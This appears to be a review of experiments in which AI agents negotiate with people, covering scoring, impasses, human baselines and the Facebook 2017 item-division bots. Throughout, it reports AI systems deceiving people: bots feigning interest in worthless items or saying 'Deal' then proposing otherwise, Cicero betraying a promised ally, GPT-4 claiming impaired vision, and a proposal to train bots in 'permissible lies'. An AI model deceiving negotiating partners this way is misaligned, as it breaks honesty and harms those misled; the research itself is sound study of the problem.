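# Experiments in which AI agents negotiate with people, and whether they outperform or exploit them

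## How the experiments are set up and scored

In experiments on human–agent negotiation, a person bargains with a computer program, called an agent, and researchers measure what each side gets. The agent may follow hand-written rules or run on a language model, a system that learns to hold a conversation from large amounts of text. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) mentions several uses for such agents, including teaching people to negotiate, giving companies an alternative to fixed prices on their websites, and advising human negotiators. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), Walmart adopted an automated platform in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts too numerous for its staff to handle one by one. Much of the research examines whether an agent gets more than the person and, if so, whether it does this by bargaining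 well or by misleading them.

Outside the laboratory, nobody can score a negotiation exactly, because nobody knows what the deal was worth to each side. Experimenters therefore assign the values themselves. Each party receives a private sheet listing what every possible outcome is worth to it, in dollars or points, and the researchers use both sheets to calculate how good a deal was for each side. Participants' pay often depends on the result, but the amounts vary widely. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, paid people $4 for taking part plus a bonus equal to their gains in one of two games. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, a Facebook experiment, paid 15 cents for a conversation and five cents more for a perfect score.

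### Haggling over one price

The simplest task is a sale. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human pairs with language models bargaining against copies of themselves. In one of its scenarios, a seller will take no less than $225,000 for a house, and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Each limit is a reservation price, the worst terms that party would accept. The range between them is the zone of possible agreement, and both sides prefer any price inside it to no sale. The sale creates a total gain of $10,000, called the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At $232,000, the seller gets $7,000 more than her limit, or 70% of the surplus, and the buyer pays $3,000 less than his, or 30%.

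A party's reservation price usually comes from its outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Textbooks call this the BATNA, for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Suppose the seller's floor is $225,000 because another buyer has offered her that sum. If that buyer raises the offer to $229,000, her floor rises with it, the surplus shrinks to $6,000, and the same price of $232,000 now gives her only half of it. A score in these experiments therefore always depends on the outside options the researchers chose. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on bargaining scenarios from business-school courses, gives a general formula. If a deal is worth u to a party and walking away is worth b, that party's surplus is s = u − b. Its share is its own surplus divided by the sum of both parties' surpluses, or s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

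If the rival offer reaches $236,000, there is no zone of possible agreement, and the right result is an impasse, meaning the negotiation ends without a deal. Zhu and colleagues used a task of this kind to screen models, keeping only those that reliably walked away.

In a one-price task the surplus is fixed, so within the zone of possible agreement one side can gain only what the other loses. An agent can therefore raise its score only by taking a larger share or by reaching a deal where talks would otherwise have failed.

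### Dividing several items

Most real negotiations involve more than a price. In the other standard task, the two sides settle several issues at once, such as the terms of a job offer or how to divide a pool of objects. Lewis and colleagues used a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole pool was worth 10 points to each side, but the sides valued the objects differently and neither could see the other's values. After ten turns they could stop without an agreement, in which case both scored zero. Both also scored zero if their reports of the deal did not match.

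Gratch and colleagues illustrate the effect of the extra items with a basket of three apples and three oranges. A man values every piece of fruit at $5, while a woman values each apple at $10 and oranges at nothing, so the basket is worth $30 to either of them. If they split each kind of fruit evenly, each gets $15 in value. If he takes all the oranges and one apple and she takes two apples, each gets $20. Negotiation researchers use the term logrolling for trades in which each side gives up what it cares about less for what it cares about more.

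The $20–$20 deal is also Pareto optimal, which means that no change can make one side better off without making the other worse off. In this deal, each side can gain only by taking apples from the other. The even cut is not Pareto optimal, because it gives her oranges that are worth nothing to her but $7.50 to him. A Pareto optimal deal need not be fair. Giving her all the apples and him all the oranges is Pareto optimal too, and it pays her $30 and him $15. That division also has the largest total of any, $45 compared with $40 for the $20–$20 deal.

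People often miss such trades because they make the fixed-pie assumption, mistakenly believing that the other side wants exactly what they want. How much they miss varies with the task. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, 23 pairs of business students negotiating a job offer reached on average 87% of the largest possible total surplus. An agent therefore has some room to do better than people by finding more trades, without taking anything from its partner, which is a reason to look at the total as well as the shares in any multi-issue result.

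### Why failed talks count

An agent that demands a lot gets good terms from partners who give in and nothing from those who leave, so counting only completed deals can make it look better than it is. Suppose an impasse is worth zero. An agent that averages 8 points per deal and reaches a deal in 60% of its talks averages 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points over all its talks. A softer agent that averages 6 points per deal and reaches a deal in 90% of its talks averages 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A table of completed deals would put the first agent two points ahead, although its overall average is 0.6 points lower.

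Which agent ranks higher depends on the value of an impasse, which the experimenters also choose. If an impasse is worth v points, the hard agent averages 4.8 + 0.4v and the soft agent averages 5.4 + 0.1v. They tie at v = 2, and the hard agent scores higher when v is above 2.

Studies of people bargaining with people show the same trade-off. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) pooled 90 studies and found that people who made ambitious first offers got much better agreements than people who made moderate ones (by 1.14 standard deviations), but reached fewer agreements (0.42 lower) and left the recipients less satisfied (0.40 lower). They warn that dropping impasses from the analysis may inflate the advantage. Many researchers seem to have done so, since 187 of the pooled effect sizes concern the value of agreements and only 13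 concern the rate of impasse. Vaccaro and colleagues studied about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents instructed by 253 people. In multi-issue tasks, agents with warmer instructions earned more points across all negotiations, including those that failed, but fewer points per completed deal.

Experimenters can also unintentionally raise or lower the impasse rate. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) point to earlier studies that used extremely narrow bargaining zones or rewarded participants for agreeing, and caution that these choices may bias the findings. An impasse rate from one experiment does not apply to another with a wider zone.

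After the talks, negotiators fill out a questionnaire that measures subjective value, which is how they feel about the deal, the process, the relationship and their own performance. Subjective value doesn't affect the score of a single encounter, but it may determine whether a person carries out the agreement willingly or deals with the same party again.

### Three comparisons

The claim that an agent outperforms people can be based on any of three comparisons, and a result in one does not imply the same result in another.

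The head-to-head gap is the agent's score minus the score of the person it negotiated with. It shows who came out ahead in those talks, but not necessarily why, because one role may have an advantage. In a property-sale task that Zhu and colleagues ran, students were always the sellers and the agent always the buyer, so if the scenario favours buyers, the gap includes that advantage. In their hiring task, they avoided this problem by assigning roles at random. The gap also doesn't show whether the person did badly, because in a multi-issue task both sides may do well, with one slightly ahead.

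To show whether an agent outperforms or exploits people, an experiment needs a human baseline, which is the average score people get on the same task when they negotiate with other people. If the agent scores above the baseline, a person would do better on average by sending the agent in her place. If people score below the baseline against the agent, they are worse off facing it than facing another person. In the Facebook experiment, the most aggressive agent outscored its human partners but did worse than people who negotiated with each other. Counting failed talks as zero, the agent averaged 4.6 points and its partners 4.2, while people paired with other people averaged 6.0. The agent fell below the baseline largely because so many of its talks ended in impasse.

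That 6.0 comes from all the human conversations Lewis and colleagues collected to train their agents, but they tested the agents on held-out scenarios, so the comparison is close but not exact. A cleaner design randomly assigns people to a human or machine opponent within one experiment. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) does this with a three-stage alternating-offers game, which participants play in real time against either another person or a GPT-based agent.

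Some studies have people negotiate only with people and models only with models, then compare the groups. Qian and colleagues had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, each with private values for the chips, and then gave groups of language models from 2024 the same starting positions. In the medium-difficulty version, the people achieved 59% of the best possible surplus and the models 62%. The totals were similar, but people proposed trades that looked fair and were often refused, while the models made generous offers, which other models accepted. This design measures how much value each group creates on its own, but not what would happen if people and models traded with each other. In that case, people might well have accepted the models' concessions and offered little in return.

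Researchers have not settled how well results from one pairing, such as two AI agents, predict results from another, such as two people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It recommends treating negotiations between AI agents as informative about human negotiation but not as a substitute for it, and using smaller samples of real people to correct for the difference.

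### Hard bargaining and exploitation

An agent that takes more than its human partner, and more than a person in its seat would have taken, may have exploited the partner or may simply have bargained hard. Hard bargaining means seeking better terms through high demands and slow concessions, without causing false beliefs. Exploitation means gaining from a false belief one has caused, or from a predictable error by the other side. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 34 studies of fixed-surplus bargaining between people, found that a hard line brings better economic results and a soft line better social and emotional ones.

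The score does not distinguish hard bargaining from deception. In the fruit basket, the woman can say truthfully that she cares only about apples, demand all three and refuse to move. If the man gives in, she has $30 and he has $15. She can also tell him falsely that she likes all fruit equally and suggest that she take the apples and he the oranges. He agrees because he believes this splits the basket evenly, at $15 each. The deal and the scores are the same in both cases, although he knew what he was conceding only in the first.

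To tell the cases apart, researchers must first compare what the agent said about its preferences with the preferences it actually had. This is easy because they assigned the preferences and keep the transcript. An agent that gives a false picture of its own preferences or outside option is misrepresenting them. But counting false statements misses a good deal of deception. *Artful paltering*, a study of human deception, defines paltering as the active use of true statements to mislead. For example, a house seller might mention that a neighbour's house sold for $238,000 last spring but leave out the two houses that have since sold for $226,000.

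So the experiment must also record what the partner believed. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a measure that they call belief misalignment:

R = (|φ − b_end| − |φ − b_start|) / n

Here φ is the truth about each relevant fact, b_start and b_end are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, n is the number of messages the speaker sent, and the bars stand for the distance summed over all the facts. Suppose the only fact is whether the woman wants oranges, and she does not, so φ = 0. If the man begins at 0.5, undecided, and two messages from her bring him to 0.9, then R = (0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.2. A positive value means the conversation moved the listener away from the truth. On 60 dialogues, this measure correlated with human ratings of deceptiveness at 0.79, compared with 0.61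 for a count of false statements. The listeners in those dialogues were language models, though, and researchers have to ask human partners what they believe.

Measuring only the change in belief can miss exploitation, particularly in bargaining. A man who makes the fixed-pie assumption may already be at 0.9 when the talks begin. The woman's lie then confirms what he thought, so his belief does not change and R is zero. R would also be zero if she said nothing about oranges, but she would still be exploiting him, because she would gain from a predictable mistake. Experiments therefore need to report the starting and final beliefs separately.

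Even with all this on record, the agent might have got the same deal honestly. In talks between language models, Zhu and colleagues found that models which lied more than their opponents took a somewhat larger share, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference. This correlation does not show that lying caused the gain, because models that lie more may also calculate better or hold out longer. Testing for that requires a control agent that makes the same demands without deceiving. If the control does worse than the deceptive agent, the difference is the gain from deception; if it does as well, hard bargaining is enough to explain the deal.

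Gratch and colleagues ran a small version of such a control. They showed 75 people a scripted negotiation over a basket of fruit and asked them to imagine being one of the parties. The other party lied about its preferences, stated them honestly or revealed nothing, then made the same offer in every case. More people accepted the offer when the other party had lied, so its statements must account for the difference. However, participants could only accept or reject the offer, whereas people in a live negotiation could also probe the claims or make a counteroffer.

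## Three readings of the evidence and where they part

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from these experiments. The deception reading is that agents trained to win learn to mislead people and profit from it. The toughness reading is that agents profit from ordinary hard bargaining, and that people respond by walking away or liking them less. The weak-bargainer reading is that agents bargain no better than people and can often be exploited. Some researchers have found support for more than one reading, as the Facebook team did when it reported evidence for both deception and toughness in the same paper.

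### Learning to deceive by learning to win

Park, Goldstein and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* (2023) makes the fullest case for the deception reading. It defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than telling the truth. Under this definition, a system deceives if its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs and makes sense given what its training rewarded, whatever the system believes or intends. A bot that keeps asking for worthless items so that it can later "concede" them qualifies, but a chatbot that gets a date wrong by accident does not.

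Park and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If developers reward a system for winning, and misleading moves help it win, training strengthens those moves, although nobody designed them. Park and colleagues expect this most in games with a social element. The poker program Pluribus bet heavily on a weak hand and scared professional players into folding. AlphaStar, which plays the war game *StarCraft II*, sent troops towards places it was not going to attack. For bargaining, they cite the Facebook bots, which Lewis and colleagues themselves described as having "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

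Park and colleagues' most important example is Cicero, Meta's system for the alliance-building board game *Diplomacy*, because its developers tried to make it honest. The researchers found game transcripts in which Cicero promised to protect a player it had already arranged to attack. They conclude that systems can learn to deceive even when their developers try to prevent it.

They also expect the problem to grow, since larger language models deceived more successfully in several of the tests they survey. In one well-known case, GPT-4 had to get a person to solve a "prove you are not a robot" puzzle and told him it had impaired vision. A human evaluator gave it hints when it got stuck, but none that suggested lying. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), makes a stronger claim, that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive once outside conditions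 trigger it.

Most of these cases establish that deception happens, but the evidence that it helps agents bargain with people is weaker. Park and colleagues credit Cicero's lies with helping it win a game, and describe the Facebook bots as misrepresenting their preferences to gain an advantage, but they have no otherwise identical honest agent to compare with either system. There is better evidence of a gain in negotiations between AI agents. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave *Diplomacy* agents a way to agree on joint plans, and found that agents which broke their agreements gained an advantage over the rest. The advantage shrank sharply when the other agents punished those that broke their agreements. Deception may therefore help most in a single encounter, and most experiments with people consist of just one.

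### Winning by toughness

Lewis and colleagues attributed their bots' results mainly to aggression. The bots that planned ahead took longer to accept a deal and tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and people often preferred to leave with nothing. Lewis and colleagues traced the bots' stubbornness to their training partner, a program that imitated people from earlier conversations. It gave in to repetition more readily than people did, so stubbornness earned more in training than with people.

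On this account the feints are secondary, because a bot can do very well without them. Lewis and colleagues print a conversation in which the bot opened by offering the items that were worthless to it, held out for the rest, and got everything it valued. It never misrepresented what it wanted.

*Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) reports on the first round of a yearly contest in which research teams submit agents to bargain with people online. The two top scorers were an agent that lied about its preferences and one that opened with extreme demands, sent angry messages and conceded slowly. The difference between their scores was not statistically significant. For most agents, the larger the share they took, the less people liked them. The organisers regarded this as a real drawback, because people with a choice seldom return to a partner they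 dislike. They also expected both lying and aggression to backfire over repeated talks.

The lying agent's results are a problem for the toughness reading. People did not like the agent less when it took more, apparently because they believed the deal was fair. If that holds up, lying avoids the resentment that limits what a tough agent can gain.

The second league tested the organisers' expectation by having each person negotiate with the same agent several times. In *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff*, Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2019) again found that people liked agents less the further ahead the agents finished, but they leave open whether winning caused the dislike. The most successful agent gave people a generous deal in the first round, claimed a favour in return in the second, and bargained hard in the third. The organisers suggest that people remember owing a favour but lose track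 of its size. If so, this agent exploited a predictable error without needing to lie, and neither the deception reading nor the toughness reading fully describes it.

### Agents as the weaker party

The weak-bargainer reading rests mostly on recent work with language models. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate the purchase of a car over terms including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The models' written reasoning reflected these priorities early and mostly correctly. A capable bargainer would use the list to offer the other side something it wanted in exchange for something valuable. The models made the concessions but often got little or nothing in return.

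When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better, and the seller worse, than when neither side knew. The final price depended far more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. The researchers then required each model to write down what it would give and what it would ask for before every offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and more talks failed among models that knew each other's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues warn that an agent may look socially intelligent while remaining "strategically fragile and exploitable".

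Shah and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the house sale. Several models playing the seller revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. The models also barely adjusted when the researchers strengthened one side's outside option or put the other under time pressure. Human pairs, studied only in the original scenario, usually settled near the middle of the zone. Some models invented outside options more often than people did. Their clumsiness elsewhere suggests that a model can be willing to misrepresent its position without having much bargaining skill.

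In both studies, however, the models bargained with other models. That people exploit them is a natural inference, since a buyer who learns the seller's lowest acceptable price in the second message can offer exactly that. The model's role also matters. In the car experiment, model buyers tended to hold back on the terms they believed the seller wanted, and buyers got the better of the deal in every condition, so a person selling to such a model might not find it easy to exploit. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them with more capable ones. Shah and colleagues found no improvement with better models, but they compared only a few small ones.

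### Whether a feint is a wrong or a bluff

People who agree that an agent feigned interest in something may still disagree about whether it wronged anyone. Park and colleagues count poker bluffs as deception, although the rules allow them and every player expects them. They define deception in terms of causing false beliefs, without specifying which ways of causing them are acceptable.

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* defines lying as asserting something one does not believe, and argues that a lie is unethical if it breaches trust the speaker has invited. Social convention largely determines whether the speaker has invited trust. The main example is a used-car sale in which the dealer claims that he cannot go below a certain price and the buyer understates her budget. Each takes the other's figure as an opening move, so neither wrongs the other. If the dealer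 also falsely claims that mechanics have just certified the airbags, he wrongs her, because convention entitles her to rely on statements about safety.

The paper supports the distinction with three general principles. Everyone could lie about reservation prices and still achieve their aims, both sides tacitly accept the risk, and both tend to gain from the resulting deal. Lies about safety fail the first two. Complete honesty can even prevent a deal, since a dealer who truthfully names his lowest price and refuses to move may lose a buyer who assumed he was bluffing.

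A small economic model makes the same point. Suppose an agent overstates the true value v of a product by an amount b, and the buyer, who expects an overstatement of b̂, subtracts that much from what she hears. She gives the agent's word a weight of α, and gives the remaining weight to other sources, which suggest a value of m. Her estimate is then:

α(v + b − b̂) + (1 − α)m

The agent benefits from exaggerating until one more unit would harm its owner by α, for instance through lost reputation. If the buyer correctly guesses the amount of exaggeration, b, she discounts it fully and isn't misled. If her guess, b̂, is too low, the exaggeration raises her estimate by α(b − b̂), and the agent gains from her false belief.

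Much therefore depends on what people expect of machines, which the paper treats as an open question. People may believe a bot's claims about price as readily as its claims about airbags. Expectations also differ between countries. American car buyers are skeptical of a dealer's "lowest price", while Scandinavian negotiators may expect both sides to disclose their situation from the start. An agent trained on American haggling could then wrong a Scandinavian customer with a claim that would be harmless to an American.

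Feigned interest in a worthless item falls somewhere between the bluff about price and the airbags. An opening request for the hats is a demand, like a high asking price, and experienced negotiators expect opening demands to shrink. But Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as generally honest, so partners had little reason to discount an interest in hats. In the scripted fruit negotiation, people accepted the offer more often after a lie about preferences, which suggests they did not discount it either. Negotiators also need to know each other's priorities to find trades that help both. If everyone feigned interest, nobody could rely on such statements, and the tactic would stop working too. A bluff about a reservation price does less damage, since a one-price sale has no trades across issues to miss.

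The two approaches lead to different policies. Park and colleagues want regulators to treat AI systems capable of deception as high-risk or unacceptable, and want laws that make such systems identifiable as machines. The trust-based paper proposes training bots to tell the permissible lies and penalizing them heavily for any others. The approaches also differ over a novice who takes an ordinary price bluff literally and pays too much. She lost money because the agent gave her a false belief, which is exploitation in the sense defined earlier, but on the trust-based account the agent did nothing unethical.

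### Four questions that separate the readings

Counting failed deals helps separate the three readings. An agent that gets more than the human baseline across all its negotiations, including impasses where no deal is reached, would be strong evidence against the weak-bargainer reading for that task. A lead that appears only among completed deals would favour the toughness reading. Successful deception should produce a high share and few impasses, because a partner who thinks the deal is fair has little reason to leave. An agent that closes nearly every deal on worse terms than people get would be a weak bargainer.

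If deceit causes the gain, as the deception reading holds, an honest control agent should earn less than a deceptive one, whereas on the toughness reading it should earn as much. Frequent lies that earn nothing would fit the weak-bargainer reading. The first league can't show whether deceit causes the gain, because its lying agent was also friendly and its aggressive agent was angry, so the two differed in much more than honesty.

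People may concede more to a machine than to a person, whatever the machine does. Researchers can test this by keeping the opponent's moves the same and varying only whether participants believe they face a machine or a person. Any extra concessions would then come from that belief, and that part of the gap would be evidence of neither deceit nor skill. Other results would favor one reading over another. If people believe a machine's claims more readily than a person's, false claims will gain it more, which would fit the deception reading. If they tolerate stubbornness from a machine that they would punish in a person, toughness will work better than it did for the Facebook bots, whose partners thought they were talking to people. If they press a machine harder because they don't mind upsetting it, they may come out ahead.

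It is still unclear whether the gaps appear with real money. Someone buying a car has more reason than an online participant to check claims, seek advice or try another seller. If customers check claims but the gap persists because they still believe false ones, that would support the deception reading. If they recognise a tough agent and go elsewhere, its lead should shrink, as the league's organisers expected. If they find a way to make an agent give in and then reuse it, that would support the weak-bargainer reading. Contests have partly tested this. Vaccaro and colleagues offered people prizes for their average results against AI agents, and *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes a pilot in which conference participants bargained with agents for a cash prize pool. These prizes reward the best scorers, whereas in a sale each side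 keeps or loses the money in its own deal.

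## Did feigned interest win points? The Facebook item-division bots of 2017

The bots that Lewis and colleagues built at Facebook in 2017 asked, in at least some negotiations, for items that were worth nothing to them, and later gave those items up as if making a concession. The experiment included no comparison that could show whether this earned the bots any points.

### How the bots learned

Lewis and colleagues first paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to negotiate in pairs, and collected 5,808 conversations. Each pair divided a pool of books, hats and balls worth a total of 10 points to each side. The values were random, but every object was worth something to at least one side and at least one object was worth something to both, so the two sides could never both score 10.

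They then trained a neural network to imitate these conversations. Given the objects and what each was worth to one side, the network learned to predict each next word, including the partner's words. A second component read the finished conversation and filled in the final division. The bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. In *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides for a talk on the project, Lewis explains that the bot only copied what people tend to write, with no knowledge of the task.

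The researchers tried two ways of raising the bot's score, separately and together. The first was reinforcement learning. Two copies of the imitation bot negotiated with each other, and only one of them learned. After each conversation, the learning copy received a credit for every word it had written:

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the bot's score in that conversation, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the conversation, t is the word's position in it, and γ is 0.95. Suppose the bot scores 9 when its average is 5. Its last word gets a credit of 4, and a word twenty places earlier gets 4 × 0.95²⁰, or about 1.4. Training makes a word more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. The learning copy practised on 4,086 simulated conversations. The researchers did not train its partner, because the bots drifted away from human language when both copies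 learned.

The second method, dialogue rollouts, changes how the bot chooses its messages. At each turn, the bot draws ten candidate messages from its language model. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' messages, and calculates its final score each time. It then sends the candidate with the highest average score.

In an example from Lewis's slides, the partner offers the bot one book and wants to keep the rest. If the bot accepts, it gets 2 points. If it refuses and demands all three hats, one simulated conversation ends with 9 points and another with 6, an average of 7.5, so it refuses. An imitation bot would be more likely to accept, because there are only a few ways to agree but many ways to make a counteroffer, so it gives any particular counteroffer a low probability.

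Rollouts can favour deception for the same reason. The people in the training data were generally honest, so the imitation bot gives deceptive messages a low probability and seldom sends them. With rollouts, a deceptive message only has to appear among the ten candidates, and one with a 5% chance on each independent draw will appear about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The bot then chooses among the candidates by their simulated points, without checking whether they are misleading. It simulates its partner with its own model of how people reply, so it may choose a feint that works on its model but would fail with a real person.

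### Scores against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the bot on Mechanical Turk, using scenarios that were not in the training data. They told participants that their partners were human, and few seemed to notice that they weren't, so the scores reflect how people treat a stubborn partner they believe is human.

| Negotiators | Points in all talks (bot vs. person) | Points in completed deals (bot vs. person) | Talks ending in a deal | Completed deals that were Pareto optimal |
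|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation bot | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 6.2 vs. 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 6.4 vs. 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| With rollouts | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 7.1 vs. 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| With both | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 8.0 vs. 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |
| Two people | 6.0 each | not reported | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The bot with both methods was the only one to outscore its partners, by 0.4 points, and the researchers give no margin of error for that gap. Facebook announced in *deal or no deal training ai bots to negotiate* that its best agent had "matched" human negotiators. That fairly describes the head-to-head gap, but the bot averaged 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitation bot's 4.7. It came out ahead because its partners averaged only 4.2, compared with 5.8 for the imitation bot's partners.

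In completed deals, the strongest bot averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation bot, while its partners averaged 7.1 instead of 7.6. The average combined score rose from 13.8 to 15.1, so most of the bot's gain did not come at its partners' expense. Some of the gain probably came from better trades, since more of its deals were Pareto optimal. Some may also have come from selection, if the talks that collapsed were the ones where both sides wanted the same things.

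The bot averaged 8.0 points per deal, so it needed a deal in 75% of its talks to match the human baseline of 6.0, but it got one in 57.2%. This comparison assumes that the human figure counts failed talks as zero. Lewis and colleagues do not say so, but it very probably does. Otherwise, people would have earned less per deal than every pairing of negotiators the researchers tested, including two imitation bots, which averaged 6.2 each despite reaching a Pareto optimal division only half the time. If failures do count as zero, people reached a deal in 80.1% of talks and averaged about 7.5 points per completed deal. That is close to the 7.25 that the rollouts bot and its partners averaged, with a similar share of Pareto optimal deals.

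The strongest bot's result holds whether or not its 6.0 average includes failed talks. If it leaves them out, the average over all talks is 0.801 × 6.0 = 4.8, still above 4.6. In that case, however, the rollouts bot's 5.2 would beat the baseline.

### The published feint

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the feints with one conversation, in which a bot and a person negotiate over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the bot, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point, and the hats and the ball were worth 2 each.

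The bot opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball would not give them anything. The bot then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The bot scored 10 and the person 6. Taken literally, only the person made a false statement about values, since the ball was worth 2 points to them. The bot asked for the books without claiming to value them, though a partner would naturally take the request as a sign of interest.

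An honest bot could have proposed the same deal at the start by asking for both hats and offering everything else. That deal gives the person 6 points and produces the largest possible total, 16 points. The person might well have accepted it.

The feint could still have helped if the person wanted to see some movement before agreeing. An honest bot could have conceded only a hat, and if the person had insisted on one, the bot would have scored 5 and the person 8. By first asking for the books, the bot had something it could give up without losing points. In this conversation, the feint may have gained the bot as much as 5 points and left the person with 2 fewer, or it may have made no difference.

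In the researchers' example of stubborn bargaining, the bot also scored 10 points to its partner's 6, but without feigning interest in any item. The item values and partners differed between the two negotiations, so this is only weak evidence that the feint was unnecessary.

It is also unclear how often a request for worthless items is a feint. The bot's reward depends only on its own points, so asking for too much doesn't hurt it unless it puts the partner off. A bot that habitually asks for nearly everything would also ask for worthless items. One could check by comparing how often the stronger bots and the imitation bot, which had no training to raise its score, asked for worthless items and then dropped them. If the stronger bots did this much more often, they had probably learned it as a tactic. Lewis and colleagues write that they found "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but give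 no count for any of the bots.

They also did not test an otherwise identical bot that was barred from asking for worthless items. Facebook's announcement called the feint "an effective negotiating tactic that people use regularly", although the experiment had not measured its effect. Experiments with agents programmed to lie, covered in the next section, come closer to testing that effect.

### Why people walked away

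The data support the toughness reading more firmly, because the strongest bot failed to reach a deal in 43% of its talks, compared with 20% for pairs of people. In one failure shown in Lewis's slides, the bot asked for the balls and the hat four times in the same words. The person offered other divisions, asked whether the bot was reading their messages, and then ended the talks with zero points rather than give in.

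The strongest bot beat the imitation bot it had practised on by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time, so its training did little to discourage repeated demands. Rollouts reinforced the habit because they used a similar program to predict the partner's replies.

The bots also learned, in the same way, to begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then propose something different. In the human conversations, such words usually came near the end and partners rarely kept bargaining after them, so the simulated partner tended to go along. This is arguably a plainer deception than asking for worthless books, since the bot announced an agreement that did not exist. Lewis and colleagues report that human partners found it frustrating.

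The pay may have made it easier to walk away without a deal. If the researchers kept the terms of the original data collection, which paid a bonus only for a perfect score, a person who took 6 points earned no more than one who took nothing. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, paid participants for every point in a version of the game where players could exchange proposals but not chat, and 482 of 483 games between two people ended in a deal. The lack of chat may also have helped, since it left less room for quarrels.

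A rerun of the game produced a more extreme case of refusal. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, randomly paired Mechanical Turk workers with one of several bots or with another worker. One bot used Facebook's reinforcement learning code, but without rollouts or the extra rounds of imitation that Lewis and colleagues had mixed in to keep the bot's language humanlike. It picked a demand and repeated it. It outscored its human partners by 2.9 to 1.8, but only 33% of its talks ended in a deal. Pairs of people averaged 5.5 and 5.3, with a deal in 78% of talks, which is close to Facebook's human baseline.

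He and colleagues also built a bot that chose its offers by hand-written rules. It estimated what its partner wanted, gave up the items it valued least relative to the partner, and took items it thought were worthless to the partner. It scored 5.2, the same as its partners, and reached a deal in 72% of talks. By logrolling without a stubborn demand, this bot scored nearly twice as many points as the other did by insisting.

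### Training against a tougher partner

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, tested whether a different training partner would fix the stubbornness. About 80% of the original human conversations ended in agreement, so a bot that imitates them accepts nearly anything. In one training conversation, the imitation bot accepted a deal that gave it 0 points and gave 8 to the bot training against it. Training with such a partner doesn't teach a bot that people can walk away.

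The researchers trained six bots, varying two things. One was the reward. They used a formula from economics in which x is the bot's own score and y is its partner's:

U = x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

A "selfish" bot has a = b = 0, so only its own points count. A "fair" bot has a = b = 0.75, so it subtracts three quarters of the point gap from its own score, whichever side is ahead. An 8–4 division in its favor is therefore worth 8 − 0.75 × 4 = 5 to it, less than the 6 it gets from an even 6–6 division.

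The bots also differed in their training partner, which was the imitation bot, a bot already trained to be selfish, or one already trained to be fair. If a conversation reached 20 messages, both sides got zero. This gave the learning bots some experience of impasse, especially when the partner also refused to yield. Each of the six bots then negotiated with about 100 people, who each took part only once. They received a base payment and a chance at a bonus that depended on their performance and effort.

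| Bot's reward | Training partner | Points in all talks (bot vs. person) | Points in completed deals (bot vs. person) | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation bot | 5.58 vs. 4.70 | 6.96 vs. 5.86 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair bot | 5.20 vs. 4.59 | 6.88 vs. 6.07 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish bot | 5.90 vs. 6.18 | 6.54 vs. 6.85 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation bot | 5.99 vs. 5.72 | 6.32 vs. 6.03 | 5.2% |
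| Fair | Fair bot | 6.04 vs. 5.87 | 6.43 vs. 6.24 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish bot | 5.80 vs. 5.59 | 6.12 vs. 5.89 | 5.2% |

Across all negotiations, the six bots' own scores did not differ significantly. In completed deals the selfish bots scored higher than the fair ones, averaging 6.79 points to 6.28, but they reached an impasse more often, which erased that advantage. The first selfish bot, which follows Facebook's standard method of reinforcement learning, outscored its partners by the widest margin but scored slightly lower than all three fair bots. People were also more satisfied with the fair bots and liked them more.

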